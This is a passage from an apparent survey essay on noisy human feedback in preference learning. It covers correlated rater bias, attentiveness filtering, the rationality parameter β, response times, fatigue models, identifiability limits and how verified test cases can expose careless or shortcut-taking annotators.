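If strain shifts raters' judgements in the same direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect, averaging won't remove the shift even when each rater works alone, and training can magnify it. In their idealised calculation, raising the share of raters who prefer an answer from 50% to 53% increases the difference in reward between the two answers by about 0.12. Training then multiplies the model's odds of giving the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real raters.

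Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. By the same paper's formula, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### When each output has only one reviewer

Usually only one person sees a particular code suggestion or chat answer, so there are no overlapping labels. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this for chat services that show a user two answers and ask which is better. The service takes one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users should choose each about equally. If μ is the chance that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's answer, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then:

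P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

They simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each, estimated how attentive each user was, and trained a model on the choices of the 80% rated most attentive. In four tests, its win rate over the untrained model was 1 to 6 points higher than when they trained on everyone's choices, and in one of them it was 64% instead of 58%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users looked alike.

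The simulated users' carelessness followed the same formula the method uses, and each user's attentiveness stayed constant. Cai and Li acknowledge that real users may pay less attention to long answers, in which case a developer would need to filter individual responses instead of whole users.

### Fitting a rationality parameter

Another approach assumes that people choose better options more often but not always:

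P(choice) ∝ exp(β · reward)

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably a person chooses the better option. If one option is worth 1 more than the other, a person picks it 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and 99% when β = 5.

Developers often assume that β is 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared this assumption with a fitted value. They simulated people giving feedback on routes through a grid, and a system used the feedback to learn which squares were valuable. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the system learned much better with the fitted value than with 1, and almost as well as with the true β.

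Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. A system that assumes β = 1 treats the choice as evidence of 2.7 to 1 that the worse option is better, while a system that assumes β = 5 treats it as evidence of 148 to 1. A system that assumes too low a value learns more cautiously, and if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward still fits their choices as well as any other. When the system also decides what kind of feedback to ask for, a β that is too high or too low can lead it to ask for a kind that people give badly.

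Ghosal and colleagues also had seven people compare routes and demonstrate them with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped the system learn from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen, so a single number for randomness can't describe every systematic error.

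It also describes inattention badly. With β = 1, it predicts that a person choosing between options that differ by 5 will make a mistake only 0.7% of the time. But a reviewer who looks at half the cases and guesses the rest gets at least 25% wrong, however obvious the difference. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes both kinds of model, one in which a less committed rater's choices become noisier and one in which the rater sometimes chooses at random. The second is the better choice for a developer who expects tired reviewers to stop looking.

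We can't estimate β from choices alone, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people which rewards to aim for and then measuring how well they did.

### Response time as evidence of strength

A choice shows which option someone prefers, but not by how much. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) notes that people who strongly want to skip a product tend to do so quickly, and proposes using the speed of a choice to measure the strength of the preference.

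The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The evidence builds up faster when the options differ more. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, and the time unit sets the threshold to 1, then:

difference in reward = average choice ÷ average response time

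With a difference of 2, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time and take 0.48 units on average. With a difference of 3, they choose it 99.8% of the time and take 0.33 units. The choices are nearly identical, but the second decision takes about a third less time. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when preferences are strong, learning from choices and response times is far more efficient than learning from choices alone. Their method also did better in experiments, including one on preferences between images, but they simulated all the response times with the same drift-diffusion model.

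The formula goes wrong if a reviewer approves everything without looking. If the reviewer takes 0.2 units each time, the average choice is 1 and the formula gives a difference of 1/0.2 = 5, which is stronger than either of the real preferences above. A quick answer may mean that the person is certain or that they don't care about the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the programmers who missed a silent defect finished in about half the time of those who fixed it, so a method that gives quick responses more weight would have given the most weight to the responses that missed the defect.

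In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to make response times more reliable by comparing each person's times only with that person's other times, since some people are always slow. In simulations, the method matched standard training with 61–83% as much data. It performed poorly on real response times from MultiPref, one of the collections Huang and colleagues later used. MultiPref's raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which may have hidden the link between speed and certainty.

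Agreement between raters worked better on the same data. It raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points, and matched standard training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement, Kaufmann and colleagues' best signal, is misleading when raters take the same shortcut. The Dawid–Skene method has the same weakness.

### Models of fatigue itself

In all these models, a person's reliability stays the same from the first item to the last. A developer could treat the same reviewer early and late in a shift as two raters with separate error rates, but estimating those rates needs many more overlapping labels. If harder items came late in the shift, the developer would also mistake their difficulty for tiredness, because the Dawid–Skene method has no term for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called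 GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability. However, GLAD assumes that raters wrongly accept and wrongly reject equally often, while tired reviewers usually lean towards one default.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models fatigue directly, in a system that decides who should label each item. The simulated annotators work for two days of three periods each. Their mood varies between periods, and their fatigue increases whenever they pass a set number of labels. Because the researchers chose these rules, the simulation can test whether a system handles that pattern of fatigue, but not whether people tire that way.

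None of these experiments measured fatigue in people. Huang et al. and Kaufmann et al. used real labels and found that giving some labels more weight can improve a model, but they didn't establish why some labels were worse than others.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

A more complicated model or a longer log would still require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. Even someone who knew what the person would do in every situation could explain that behaviour with any reward function, by choosing a planner to match.

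A doctor who overrides every kidney alert may want to override them and be acting sensibly, may want to follow them but do the opposite, or may have no preference and click out of habit. The log would be the same in all three cases.

We might hope to rule out the strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because the strange explanations are often simpler. A person who wants exactly what they do needs no account of their mistakes, whereas a realistic description of human errors is long. For any reasonable explanation, there is also an equally simple one in which the person wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. (The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".)

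In practice, developers can safely assume that most doctors aren't trying to harm their patients, which rules out the second explanation. Telling a sensible override from a habitual one is harder, because both are common.

Other results show similar limits in more practical models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs can't identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that raters would need to rank three or more answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that yes-or-no labels alone aren't always enough to determine what a new kind of rater wants, and that adding response times solves this if people's decisions follow the drift-diffusion model. This is another assumption about how people decide, and it fails for a reviewer who clicks without looking.

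### What a few verified cases can settle

Verified cases supply information that the log lacks. Suppose users choose the stronger model's answer 60% of the time. Cai and Li point out that these users may be fully attentive and prefer it 60% of the time (μ = 0.6, η = 1), or they may be only 20% attentive but always prefer it when they look (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Both explanations give 60%, so collecting more choices wouldn't show which is right. If experts carefully judged 40 comparisons, they would prefer the stronger model in about 24 of them under the first explanation and in all 40 under the second. Cai and Li suggest that a few tens of expert judgements are enough to estimate μ.

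Such a small number of cases can be enough because they are needed only to estimate one or two unknown numbers, while the rest of the training uses the large log. They are most useful where the competing explanations predict different answers. Twenty comparisons in which the longer answer is known to be worse would expose the raters who always choose the longer answer, because those raters would get all twenty wrong.

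*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many of an annotator's labels an expert would have to check to tell whether that annotator was working carefully. On three collections of preferences, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 labels per annotator. On a fourth, where one answer was usually clearly better, it needed far fewer.

Their formula for how often an annotator agrees with an expert explains the difference. Suppose the choices are so close that a careful annotator would agree with the expert only 60% of the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items would agree 58% of the time, and detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 2,400 checks. If every item has a clear answer, the rates are 100% and 90%, and about 36 checks are enough. Test cases should therefore have answers that are clear to anyone who looks properly but that nobody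 can guess without looking.

As a cheaper check, Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some items twice to see whether they give the same answer. This detects random guessing without an expert and allows for real differences in taste. But a reviewer who approves everything, or always picks the longer answer, would still pass because their answers are consistent.

A developer could also plant verified cases at the start and end of a shift, measure people's error rates on them, and use those rates to give late labels less weight. If a team's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, 100 cases at each end of the shift would be enough to detect the drop. As with Sophos's audit, the answers must come from a source that doesn't share the reviewers' habits. Questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better, may have no correct answer to check against.
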